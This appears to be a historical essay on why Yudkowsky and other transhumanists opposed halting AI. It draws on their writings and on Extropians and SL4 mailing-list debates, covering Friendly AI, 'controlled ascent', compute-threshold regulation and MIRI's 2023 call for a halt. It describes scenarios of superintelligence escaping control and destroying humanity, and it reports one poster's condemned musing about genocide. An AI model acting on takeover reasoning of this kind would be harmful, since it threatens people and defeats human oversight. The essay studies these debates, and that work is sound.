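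His case for haste was partly about survival. He argued that sooner or later somebody will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people can only choose which comes first, and "at least intelligence can have conscience". He also questioned the point of leaving the issue to "a later generation", even if that were possible, because that generation would face the same choice and many people alive when he wrote would have died of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way "right up to Apotheosis".

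Yudkowsky gave this value reason while supposing that a delay could be achieved, as More had done in his reply to Joy. But More was willing to turn down better odds of survival, whereas Yudkowsky assumed that waiting would not improve them. A delay that removes none of the risk can't justify even one death, and people with no interest in becoming posthuman could agree. The passage shows that he would have refused a delay he considered useless, but leaves open what he would have thought of one that gave researchers time to make AI safe. He also gave a feasibility reason, that the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the key technologies into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

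He then imagined that people knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He wrote that even this "Shiva-Singularity" might be a goal for everyone to share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. The hope of a longer life can't explain this view, since nobody would survive. He apparently valued greater minds for their own sake. However, he believed humanity could not continue forever with minds like today's, so he was only comparing ways for the species to end.

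He also opposed any ban on nanotechnology, although he expected the technology to lead to a short global war and wanted AI to arrive first. He thought that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that futurists who tried to suppress each other's favourite technologies would all lose. He feared that rules for nanotechnology would lead to rules for AI, and he couldn't rule out that AI hardware would depend on nanotechnology. He compared trying to navigate the future this way to steering a car "by shooting out the tires".

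Yudkowsky mainly feared AI but opposed banning it, and hope for its benefits is unlikely to be the reason, although two of his arguments do lead back to that hope. He also traced the movement's dislike of suppression to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" and libertarian science fiction, while admitting that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". His politics may therefore have turned him against bans independently of his hopes and his view of what governments could enforce.

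### A plan that expected a ban

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated that, at the rate of progress at the time, nanotechnology would probably arrive by about 2010 and AI by about 2020. To keep nanotechnology from arriving first, his programme had to bring AI forward by ten years. He wrote that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020, so he chose the earlier date more out of fear of nanotechnology than impatience for utopia.

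If nanotechnology came first, he wanted a group of people to survive in a self-sustaining station in space. He put the survival of the species above that of individuals, because the survivors would sooner or later build an AI. But he also wrote that "it's not enough to just stay alive", because the point of surviving was to win.

He thought the United States was unlikely to enact a complete and enforceable ban on AI research, but he suggested preparing for one by keeping copies of the project's work in several countries and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. The programmers might also have to go underground and submit their code anonymously. He saw "some slight chance" that legislators would give up on a ban if they could see that it would only send the project abroad and harm their own industry.

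He also hoped to start a commercial AI industry, whose profits would pay for much of the research. So in 2000 he was planning to help make a ban fail, as well as predicting that it would. This is good evidence that he would have resisted a ban that had some chance of working, though his reason may have been that he thought AI was humanity's best protection against nanotechnology. Little came of these plans. In a note added after he founded the Singularity Institute that July, he described much of the document as obsolete.

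The document also recommends introducing readers to the exciting side of the singularity before the risks. Yudkowsky thought someone emotionally attached to Apotheosis would find it easier to accept that the risks were necessary. He considered this a legitimate appeal to emotion, but thought it would be unethical to use the attachment to persuade people that there were no risks. His own hopes for the singularity may also have made him more tolerant of the danger.

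### What Friendly AI was meant to achieve

Yudkowsky originally thought that nobody needed to make a superintelligence friendly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled that a "philosophical blunder" at sixteen led him to believe he could build a powerful self-improving AI and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty. He was already trying to bring about the singularity by then, so Friendly AI began as a correction to an existing plan.

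Yudkowsky (2001) described the corrected plan at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He already considered an unfriendly superintelligence loose on the internet a total loss for humanity, so making AI safe was essential. But he wanted much more from AI than safety, and one of his short summaries of friendliness was the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

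In section 5.9 he called the result he hoped for a "Transition Guide", a friendly AI well above human ability that would help humanity through the singularity. He expected its help to lead to "apotheosis", which he described in almost the same words as in the *Principles*, as endless growth for every human being and "life without bound, without end". He thought the Guide would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the Solar System that would prevent anyone from abusing another mind. The Sysop would presumably offer each person a choice between staying on Earth and moving their mind into a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

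This was his guess, and he did not intend to build it into the AI. The Guide would need enough philosophical understanding to decide whether he or "the Luddites" were wrong about the value of death. But he wanted it to move quickly, and saw no good reason for it not to "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" as long as he was right that power corrupts only humans.

The same document proposes a kind of pause, which Yudkowsky called "controlled ascent". If an AI started to improve itself rapidly before its programmers had finished making it friendly, they should ask it to slow down while they caught up. In his example, a simple system that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day stops improving itself after 50,000 unchecked improvements, and shuts down at 51,000.

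He wanted any such delay to be short, so that a careless rival could not overtake the project. He wrote that a permanent delay was "probably impossible to justify in any normative goal system", that is, under any reasonable set of aims. This counts as a values-based reason against a permanent halt, although he was discussing an AI on the verge of superintelligence and not a ban on research.

### The argument against slowing Friendly AI

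In section 6, the policy chapter, Yudkowsky argued for speed on grounds that depend much less on utopia. He thought a friendly AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, so people should develop AI first. Bostrom gave a similar reason for wanting superintelligence early.

Yudkowsky's more original argument was about computing power. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, because brute force can replace insight, but they do little to make an AI friendly. In 2001 he thought that anyone brilliant enough to build an AI with the available computers would probably be brilliant enough to make it safe. As computers improved, less able people would be able to build one, and eventually somebody might do so by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally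 feasible".

The weakness of this argument is that a delay would give researchers time to learn how to make AI friendly, as well as giving computers time to improve. Whether researchers would gain more than they lost depends on how hard that problem is. Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI. On that estimate, a careful project would hardly fall behind a careless one, and extra years would be of little use. By 2004 he believed that friendliness was the harder part, and if so, both conclusions are doubtful.

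He also warned that trying and failing to avoid all risk could be worse than accepting some. Suppose one plan has a 5 percent chance of avoiding existential risk entirely and a 95 percent chance of leading to a 90 percent risk. Its overall risk is 85.5 percent, but people might still prefer it to a plan with a fixed risk of 20 percent.

Let s be the chance that a halt succeeds, u the risk of extinction if it fails, and w the risk if careful developers go ahead. If a successful halt removes the risk completely, attempting one is safer when

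(1 − s)u < w, or equivalently s > 1 − w/u.

Yudkowsky chose figures of 90 percent for u and 20 percent for w to illustrate a mistake in reasoning, not as estimates. With those figures, the halt would need at least a 78 percent chance of success. But if a failed attempt raised the risk only from 20 to 25 percent, a chance of just over 20 percent would be enough. His case against a halt therefore had to show both that it would probably fail and that failure would do a lot of damage. Neither claim depends on utopia, because the inequality counts only the chance of survival.

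### Relinquishment and the missing utopia

In section 6.2.2 Yudkowsky called Joy's proposal "implausible to the point of impossibility". He objected to Joy's repeated use of "we", arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could end world hunger far more easily. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries might ban AI research. Growing computing power would then put AI within reach of states that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He added that anyone who claimed to be able to stop the progress of computers should first rid the world of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

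The last steps of this argument are the most doubtful. If the first superintelligence needs an enormous data centre, inspectors will have far fewer places to watch than if it can run in a basement. Yudkowsky expected the necessary computing power to become cheap, but that could take decades even if he was right. A ban that lasted until then might still give researchers valuable time.

He thought that a failed ban would take AI projects out of public view, stop academics from learning about Friendly AI and give the lead to groups that cared less about it. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban would do harm by spreading the idea that AI is evil. He instead recommended "selective support", choosing the technology one wants to come first and helping it along. This can do some good from the start, whereas a ban achieves nothing without a great deal of political power.

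He did not say in the section that relinquishment would deprive people of their chance of endless life, and he mentioned no cures or apotheosis. His only moral complaint was about the tactics of some campaigners, which he accepted were not essential to the proposal. By contrast, Kurzweil and More had both made the lost benefits a large part of their replies to Joy.

Yudkowsky still cared about those benefits, and they gave him a reason to oppose delay, though he didn't use it here. He had revised *The Singularitarian Principles* on 19 April 2001, less than two months before he published *Creating Friendly AI*, and the revised text still contains the passage about his grandparents. *Creating Friendly AI* itself describes apotheosis only a few pages before the policy chapter.

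He probably left the argument out because he did not need it. Someone who thinks a ban is impossible doesn't have to show that it would also be undesirable, and an argument about survival can persuade people who don't want to become posthuman. He is less likely to have left it out for tactical reasons. *The Plan to Singularity* had advised supporters to keep the most startling ideas out of introductory articles, but *Creating Friendly AI* was not an introductory article, and anyone who read it in order would have reached the apotheosis first. The omission is good evidence that he considered the feasibility reasons sufficient, but not that he would have accepted a ban that worked.

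Yudkowsky was more willing to discuss his opponents' motives. He thought that people who hear of a threat "flinch away" from it and feel a need to do something, even if it makes matters worse. They then have to believe that somebody can stop the technology. His own side could make the opposite mistake, because people who long for the singularity have a motive to believe that nobody can stop it. Having a motive for either belief does not show that the belief is false.

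### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that they would have killed everyone if they had worked. "I knew I had to stop", he wrote. He meant that he had to stop planning to code an AI and admit that he didn't yet know how to make one safe, not that governments should stop anyone else.

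He also tried to explain why he had not stopped in 2001, when he already knew that friendliness was a problem. His younger self "might also have flinched away" from losing momentum towards a singularity that seemed "so right and so necessary". He thought status was a bigger reason, because AI researchers respected people who were ready to write code and he wanted to be one of them. Above all, he had not felt that disaster could happen. He had grown up loving technology and believed that the future was "indestructible". Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he thought nothing could go wrong with the singularity if people survived to reach it.

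According to this account, his enthusiasm affected him mainly by making the danger seem unreal. More's argument implies something different, a bet in which someone accepts a high risk because the prize is worth it. People who make that bet can say how much risk they would accept. Someone whose hopes have distorted their estimate of the risk may sincerely say they would accept very little, and still go ahead with something extremely dangerous. Asking how they would respond to a treaty that worked would not reveal this influence.

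Yudkowsky wrote the essay about six years after the events to teach readers a lesson about reasoning, and he may have simplified the story. But he had little to gain by admitting that status and wishful thinking had motivated him, which makes his account more believable.

Yudkowsky also gave up one of his arguments for haste. He had once said that if a project delayed its work to make it safe, less careful projects would win the race. He now thought that people who said this feared losing to a rival more than they feared killing everyone themselves. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later cofounded DeepMind, objected in a comment that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so Yudkowsky's project was unlikely to come first. Another reader replied that getting there faster was pointless without knowing that the result would be good.

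The reply explains why a careful developer should stop, but it does not answer Legg's worry about everyone else. An enforceable halt on all developers would answer it, but Yudkowsky did not propose one. Another reader quoted his message of 9 December 2002, which offered his ideas to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on enhancing human intelligence. He thought such work got too little attention to win support, while Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every couple of years, "goes on ticking". The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of mind, but Yudkowsky was evidently still looking for a faster or safer technology, not a way to stop one.

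Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger had risen sharply, yet he did not call for a halt until 2023. If his main objection to a halt had been the loss of utopia, it should have weakened, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would not bring utopia either. He still proposed no halt, which suggests that after 2002 he rejected one mostly because he thought it could not work. Another reason to carry on was that he still hoped to solve the problem of Friendly AI himself.

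### What the AI was for after 2002

By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that extinction was the default outcome. He wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". He meant that careless programmers might train an AI to make people smile, and it would then cover the solar system with tiny pictures of smiles.

Yudkowsky's essay proposed that a friendly AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were, and then act where those wishes agree. He summed up the proposal's purpose in the phrase "Defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature". He wanted to protect the six billion people then alive and the trillions or more who might one day live among the stars, and to preserve the qualities he valued in people, such as love, fairness and fun.

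He still hoped for a kind of utopia, which he now called a "Nice Place To Live". He counted growing old and dying among the present "background rules" of life, and he wanted the opposite. In 2001 he had expected the AI to race to superintelligence and transform the Solar System, but now he wrote of "emergency first aid" and a "breathing space" in which humanity could grow up. His one piece of advice for people after the singularity was "Take it sloooow."

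This patience applied only once a friendly superintelligence existed. Until then he expected a race against what he called "meddling dabblers", who would need less skill every year as computers improved. He was so worried about distraction that he made members of the SL4 list donate to the Singularity Institute before they could argue about what kind of world the AI would create. The price was $10 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the singularity.

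Yudkowsky still hoped for utopia after he gave up his haste to reach it. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page on his website, he had asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. He returned to these questions in the winter of 2008–09, shortly after he described the end of his "childhood technophilia", in a series of essays for the blog Overcoming Bias. The essays later moved to LessWrong. These questions matter to the purpose of Friendly AI because people have less to gain from building it if endless life would be tedious.

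### How large benefits make a ban harder to enforce

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the institute's short introduction to its work, said that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Ten years earlier, its stated mission had been to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It still promoted Friendly AI, but now as its "primary approach to reducing AI risks".

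The authors mentioned Joy's proposal to restrict dangerous technologies and gave two replies. One was that well-designed AI could offer benefits as enormous as the risks. It could help people to eradicate diseases, avoid nuclear disaster and live "richer, more meaningful lives". The other was that the prospect of these benefits, together with the competitive advantages of AI, would make a global treaty difficult to enforce. The first reply is a value reason, but the second turns the same benefits into a feasibility reason:

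1. Advanced AI would bring great benefits, and an advantage over rivals, to whoever had it.
2. Governments and companies would expect this.
3. So many of them would be tempted to stay out of a treaty or to break it secretly.
4. So a treaty would be difficult to enforce.

The argument becomes clearer if the treaty carries a penalty. Let c be the chance of catastrophe as a government sees it, G what it expects to gain from an AI that works, and L what it would lose in a catastrophe. Let F be the expected penalty for cheating, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The government has reason to cheat if

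(1 − c)G − cL > F.

A bigger prize makes cheating more tempting, but the temptation also depends on how a government judges the risk. Suppose that G is 100 and L is 1,000. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent expects to gain 45 by cheating, so only a larger penalty would deter it. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent expects to lose 10, and would obey the treaty even without a penalty. The benefits therefore make a treaty hard to enforce mainly among governments that doubt the danger, and convincing them that the danger is real might achieve more than inspections. But one sufficiently optimistic government could break the treaty, much as Merkle had argued about his 0.01 percent.

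The prospect of a military or commercial lead gives a country a reason to cheat on a treaty halting AI, even if it would prefer that nobody built the AI, because the lead goes to whoever builds it first. A cure for cancer might reach every country regardless of who discovered it, so the hope of one is a reason not to sign a treaty but a weaker reason to break one secretly. Governments can also use benefits to keep countries in a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty could similarly share the gains from weaker, safer systems.

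Yudkowsky and colleagues were less dismissive of international action than Yudkowsky had been in 2001. They called a treaty difficult rather than impossible to enforce, and one of the subjects they thought deserved research was how countries could cooperate and avoid an AI arms race.

Their argument about enforcement rests on what other people want. Someone who dreads the singularity could accept every step of it, so it is not evidence that the authors' own hopes turned them against a treaty. But the argument makes hope and feasibility harder to separate. An engineer might oppose closing his country's laboratories because he expects foreign ones to carry on. He would have much less reason to expect this if nobody thought AI would cure dementia or win wars.

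## What the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists show about motives

More and Yudkowsky wrote their policy documents partly for outsiders, many of whom did not want to become posthuman. On the extropians and SL4 email lists they wrote mostly to other transhumanists, so they had little reason to play down a hope their readers shared. If they opposed restrictions on AI mainly because they hoped for immortality, they would probably have said so there. But people also leave out what everyone around them already believes, so silence about immortality is weaker evidence than a clear statement.

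### What survives of the lists

The extropians list began in 1991, but its first five years are lost. In August 1996 More told a member that no archive of them existed, and that a web archive had started a couple of weeks earlier. *History/archive of list*, another message from that month, refers to the list as having been "private". The web archive holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The successor list brings the total to 256,000 over twenty years. SL4's archive starts in February 2000.

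Many people wrote to both lists. In June 2006, for example, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sent the same message to SL4, the Extropy Institute's chat list, the World Transhumanist Association's list and a list about artificial general intelligence. An argument that appears on two lists may therefore come from the same few people.

Nobody knows how many subscribers read without writing, or whether they agreed with those who wrote. Some readers weren't subscribers. M. E. Smith, who recommended Joy's essay to the extropians in March 2000, preferred to skim the archive.

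People on the lists were also trying to win arguments, which can change what a person believes as well as what they write. In December 2004, Yudkowsky described this as a bias he struggled with, "the tendency for your answers to change depending on the questions people ask you". A couple of dozen messages out of hundreds of thousands can show that somebody gave a particular reason, but not how many others shared it.

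### An immortalist who wanted AI curbed

In a thread from September 1999, the hope of immortality led one member to favour restraint. Edwin Evans had written that he would not object if governments banned assemblers. He thought a ban could be "quite effective" because nanotechnology takes a lot of money and organisation to develop. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* by quoting "Transtopian" principles for people who wanted to become immortal superintelligences. Their author favoured uploading (copying a mind into a computer), but called conscious AI "one of the biggest liabilities" and wanted research on it "curbed if necessary".

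Yudkowsky argued that if futurists tried to ban each other's technologies, they would leave all of those technologies to "renegade states and criminals". This argument is about whether bans would work, and he later included it in his Singularitarian principles.

A poster who signed himself den Otter, and who wrote the Transtopian principles, replied the same day. He did not expect the American military to obey a civilian ban, but thought alarming the government would make it tighten security around its projects, which would "buy us some time". When Yudkowsky asked who would get this time, den Otter answered, "Everyone. Mankind."

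Den Otter wanted to live forever at least as much as Yudkowsky did. He thought people should become superintelligences themselves, so he saw an AI that became superintelligent first as a threat to his plan as well as to his life. Hope for a posthuman future can therefore be a reason to slow AI down for someone who expects to reach that future another way.

Yudkowsky then narrowed his position. He opposed suppressing research but was "fully in favor" of stopping a dangerous technology from spreading once somebody had it. If the nanotechnology company Zyvex succeeded, he wanted it to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could. Another member complained of "control freaks" who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves, and named Yudkowsky and den Otter as the worst on the mailing list.

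This complaint fits the movement's politics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that "the vast majority of Extropians are radical libertarians". Radical libertarians might reject a government ban whatever they expected from AI. Yudkowsky's email signature in 1999 included "Voting for Libertarians", although letting one company conquer the world would conflict with libertarian principles.

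### Reactions to Joy

In *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, posted to the Extropians list on 13 March 2000, Smith (2000) called Joy's article thoughtful, well informed and "quite anti-extropian". Smith expected many on the list to disagree with the article because Joy thought people could and should prevent the end of humanity, but predicted that an overwhelming majority of the public would side with Joy.

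Another member, who had not yet read the article, replied that afternoon and distinguished the end of humanity "as we know it" from the end of every intelligence resembling ours. The member wrote that Extropians would not support a world of mindless grey goo, but accepted that people might change greatly or even cease to be biological. Some, like Moravec, even accepted robots replacing humanity, since they would be our "Mind Children". The member added that nobody fights their own children to stop them taking over the Earth, and that fighting the mind children sounded like "mindless genetic programming" and needed a better justification.

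This is a value reason, but it has nothing to do with curing disease or living longer. The nurse who wants AI to cure dementia would change her mind if she thought it would kill her patients, but someone who regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs might still want AI even if it killed people, as long as the AIs had minds worth having. The message is not evidence that many extropians thought this way, because the writer presented Moravec's view as more extreme than the usual one, did not quite endorse it, and asked for better arguments against it.

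More's press release reached the list two months later. In one sentence of his summary, he gave a feasibility reason, that holding back would "shift power into dangerous hands", and a value reason, that it would mean complicity in death.

In April 2001 Brian Atkins, who had cofounded the Singularity Institute the year before, posted notes on a radio talk by Joy. He thought Joy was still "awfully clueless" when it came to real answers. By Atkins's account, Joy said that most people who responded to him either denied the technologies would arrive or said nobody could do anything about them. If Joy was right, his critics often argued from feasibility, though he was describing responses in general, not those on this list.

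### "Hold the horses"

Joy also had a supporter on the list, Eugen Leitl, who had been posting since at least 1996. In spring 2001 Leitl wrote that Joy was "right on the money". Leitl wanted to "hold the horses until we're ready", not to give AI up forever. He thought even a small chance of catastrophe made the attempt a terrible idea.

In his answer on 30 April, Yudkowsky argued, as in *Creating Friendly AI*, that trying and failing to avoid all risk can be worse than accepting some. He attributed Joy's position to an "emotional intolerance" of existential risk. He asked Leitl to explain why slowing down would reduce the risk, in as much detail as he himself had explained why it would increase it. He did not mention people who would die of old age during the delay.

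The next day Leitl explained that he feared computers were improving faster than people's ability to program them, which would soon leave a huge amount of computing power underused on the network. Somebody might evolve an AI that used that power far more efficiently, and people could then die as "a simple side effect" of its growth. Uploading would take longer because the brain is so hard to copy, but Leitl hoped people could upload before such an AI appeared and gradually become indistinguishable from AIs. He admitted that the first people to upload might lose patience with everyone else, "in which case we're dead meat, too".

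The two men were still arguing in June 2002. Leitl wanted a ban on "critical" AI research, meaning research that could set off runaway self-improvement, and treated its enforcement as a separate question. On 9 June Yudkowsky replied that enforcement was "the crux of the entire issue". He argued that attempts to slow research would affect nonprofit and university projects before commercial ones, commercial projects before military ones, and democracies before rogue states. He did not think even a world government that outlawed networked computers could prevent AI. He repeatedly asked for a concrete alternative, and Leitl admitted he had none.

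Yudkowsky also wrote that humanity faced either a successful singularity or extinction. If so, no civilisation could halt permanently and survive, so there is no point in asking whether a permanent halt would be desirable. A temporary halt, however, could make the successful outcome more likely. Yudkowsky objected that the careful projects would stop first, but a treaty covering every project equally would meet that objection.

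Yudkowsky was writing to people who mostly wanted to live forever, and they might have welcomed an argument about the people who would die during a delay. He relied on enforcement instead, which suggests he found that objection more decisive. However, Leitl shared many of their hopes, so pointing to the likely deaths would not have distinguished Yudkowsky's position from Leitl's.

### Counting the dead

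Yudkowsky knew the argument from lost lives. In June 2001 Robert Bradbury, another member, won applause at a public discussion by saying that opponents of new technology had "the blood of billions" on their hands. He was referring to life-saving biotechnologies. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Suppressing technologies can kill people*, thought this soundbite would work better against transhumanists than for them, and suggested his title instead. Bradbury agreed. He wanted somebody to compare the years of life lost in wars with the years gained from medicine and seat belts, and thought the result would decide whether the new slogan should say "will" instead of "can".

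Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* at about the same time, and its policy chapter does not mention such deaths. So he knew the argument but did not use it for AI. One explanation is that a slogan about blood can "point both ways", as he told Bradbury. If someone blames opponents of AI for deaths from disease, the opponents can ask who would be to blame if AI killed everyone.

On 16 September 2001, five days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Bradbury (2001) took the argument against delay much further. In *TERRORISM*, he asked whether genocide in Afghanistan was "the logical solution". He argued that if Afghans, or people they supported, delayed advanced technology by six months or more, "the value of their lives is negative". In a calculation preserved in a reply, he put the country's population at about 25 million, which is also roughly how many people then died worldwide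 in six months.

One contributor to the thread assumed that extropians sought "practical immortality" and called anything that delayed it "a crime against our goals", because hundreds of thousands would die in the meantime. But the contributor also counted any activity that causes death as a crime against those goals, which is a reason against killing anyone.

Other members were appalled. Carlos Gonzalia wrote that Bradbury had "scared the hell out of me". Anders Sandberg, a leading Swedish transhumanist, objected that Bradbury valued people only for their usefulness towards a goal, and asked him what he thought human life and transhumanism were about. In *MORALITY*, Bradbury (2001) apologised for the distress but defended the reasoning as consequentialist and compared it to triage. He valued the 5,000 people then thought to have died in the attacks at $7.5 billion in lost earnings, and asked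 how many Afghan lives that was worth.

The thread is about technology in general and does not mention a halt to AI, but it shows that at least one extropian thought the harm of delay outweighed almost any other moral concern. People who shared his hopes could still find this monstrous, so hoping to end death did not commit anyone to pursuing speed regardless of the harm.

### Hibbard's call for regulation

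The most detailed argument about government control took place on SL4 in May 2003. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked the Singularity Institute for ignoring politics. Yudkowsky had written that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and had trusted the most advanced projects to have the researchers best able to make AI friendly. Hibbard replied that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs, on computers costing billions of dollars, and would give them goals such as profit and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone, through an agency that monitored AI development.

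Yudkowsky answered on 10 May that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was someone doing it by accident. He thought anyone who tried to make an AI serve a narrow interest would fail to control it, so people fighting over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He did not believe officials could tell whether a design was safe by inspecting it. He also said he could not write guidelines that would protect a project unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them.

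He added that he was worried only about AIs capable of rapid self-improvement. If AI developed gradually and officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". His objection to regulation therefore depended on a prediction about how AI would develop. Goertzel also thought the main dispute was over the speed of change, since gradual change would leave time for regulation and peer review.

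On 26 May Hibbard set out three options: prohibit AI as Joy wanted, allow it without regulation, or regulate it. He thought most SL4 members favoured no regulation. This is a rough impression from an opponent of that view, but the exchange contains no better estimate. Hibbard was the list's main advocate of regulation and thought unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe. Even so, he rejected prohibition as "technically impossible and politically unlikely", because people would want the benefits and outlaws could build AI anyway.

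Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied on 29 May with a draft rule that any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial goal. This threshold was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence might first appear.

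In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Investigators would look for illegal projects by tracking the computing resources and expert designers they need. Since only a few factories make chips, the government could require them to put a control in every powerful chip. The chips would detect when they had been linked into a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. Treaties would extend the system abroad under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hibbard conceded that the plan could fail if someone reached human-level intelligence with far less computing power.

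Yudkowsky attacked the goal Hibbard had chosen. In a passage Hibbard quoted, he wrote that an AI trained to value the outward signs of happiness could satisfy that goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The goal would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. This is a serious objection to the required goal, but it doesn't apply to the limit on computing power. A rule that only forbade learning machines above the limit would have been close to an enforceable halt, and inspectors would not have needed to understand anyone's design.

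Yudkowsky also objected to Congress, which he thought was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". He denied that democracy made people infallible, and thought that those who felt they had the voters' authority behind them would lack the humility to survive the singularity. Hibbard took this as contempt for ordinary people. In May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce the institute's design except through government.

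Yudkowsky's distrust of Congress could reflect a belief that regulation cannot work, or a preference for leaving the future to people like himself. Neither motive depends on wanting to live forever, and in his replies to Hibbard he did not object that regulation would delay cures.

### Sorting the messages

The table groups the main messages by the reasons their writers gave.

| Date | Writer | Technology | Position on restraint |
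|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology, AI | Against: feasibility |
| September 1999 | den Otter | AI | For curbing it |
| March 2000 | Reply to Smith | AI | Sceptical: value |
| May 2000 | More | Joy's three technologies | Against: both |
| April 2001 | Yudkowsky | AI | Against: feasibility |
| May 2001 | Leitl | AI | For delay |
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky, Bradbury | Mainly biotechnology | Against: value |
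| September 2001 | Bradbury | Technology in general | Against delay: value |
| June 2002 | Yudkowsky | AI | Against: feasibility |
| May 2003 | Yudkowsky | AI | Against regulation: feasibility |
| May 2003 | Hibbard | AI | Against a ban: feasibility; for regulation |

Writers who argued only from the deaths that delay would cause were discussing biotechnology or technology in general, while those discussing AI mostly argued about whether restraint could work. This is only weak evidence against the idea that hope of a longer life was the main reason for opposing a halt, because four of the five entries on feasibility are Yudkowsky's and another regular poster might have argued differently. Den Otter and Leitl are more informative, because they show that someone could hope to become posthuman and still want AI delayed.

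### When superintelligence seemed certain to be kind

Some people opposed delay because they thought AI was safe, a reason based on neither values nor feasibility. In the message of 29 December 2004 about the biases of debate, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been "so mistaken" about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He partly blamed his parents and other people, who had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, and arguing against them had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about AI.

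If every superintelligence is certain to be benevolent, waiting cannot make it safer. The reduction in risk from a delay, r in the earlier calculations, is then zero, so delay cannot justify even one death. Nobody needs to design the AI's goals or worry about who builds it first. The only remaining dangers are those that might destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives, such as nanotechnology, and they are a reason to hurry. Someone with ordinary hopes for AI who held this belief would also oppose delay, so a believer's opposition is little evidence of how much they want immortality.

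It is unclear exactly when Yudkowsky gave up the belief. In September 1999, shortly before he turned twenty, he was already warning the extropians list that "insane Powers", meaning superintelligences, might kill everyone. But he had not yet started writing about Friendly AI, and he later said that he came to take the danger seriously only in stages, which suggests that he held parts of the old view for some time.

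By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky had replaced it with nearly the opposite view. Justin Corwin had written about how AI companies might make money before the world changed completely, and Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "the survival of humane life", which required someone to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unsafe one. He wrote that he was planning to prevent an AI from turning the solar system into paperclips, and knew of no other consideration "that ought to be overriding that". If he meant this, he would have had to accept any halt he believed would make survival more likely, however long it postponed the end of ageing.

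## MIRI's call for a halt and the goals it kept

In March 2023 Yudkowsky asked governments to stop the development of powerful AI everywhere and indefinitely, though in 2001 he had dismissed a similar proposal by Joy as nearly impossible. MIRI took up the same aim in 2023 and still held it in 2026, while continuing to say that humanity should one day build superintelligence.

### From "Death With Dignity" to a moratorium

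MIRI had spent most of the previous two decades hoping for a technical solution to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. By December 2020, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had judged that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed".

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was sincere. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises his argument that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He concludes that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival and think of this as dying with dignity.

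The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to their logarithm, so raising the chance from 1 to 2 percent adds about as much to the log odds as raising it from 33 to 50 percent. The second improvement would save about seventeen times as many lives in expectation, but someone who expects to fail can use log odds to see small improvements as worth the effort.

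Yudkowsky did not call for stopping AI until a year later, in an article for TIME. He had declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that if the first attempt failed, people would not survive to learn from it.

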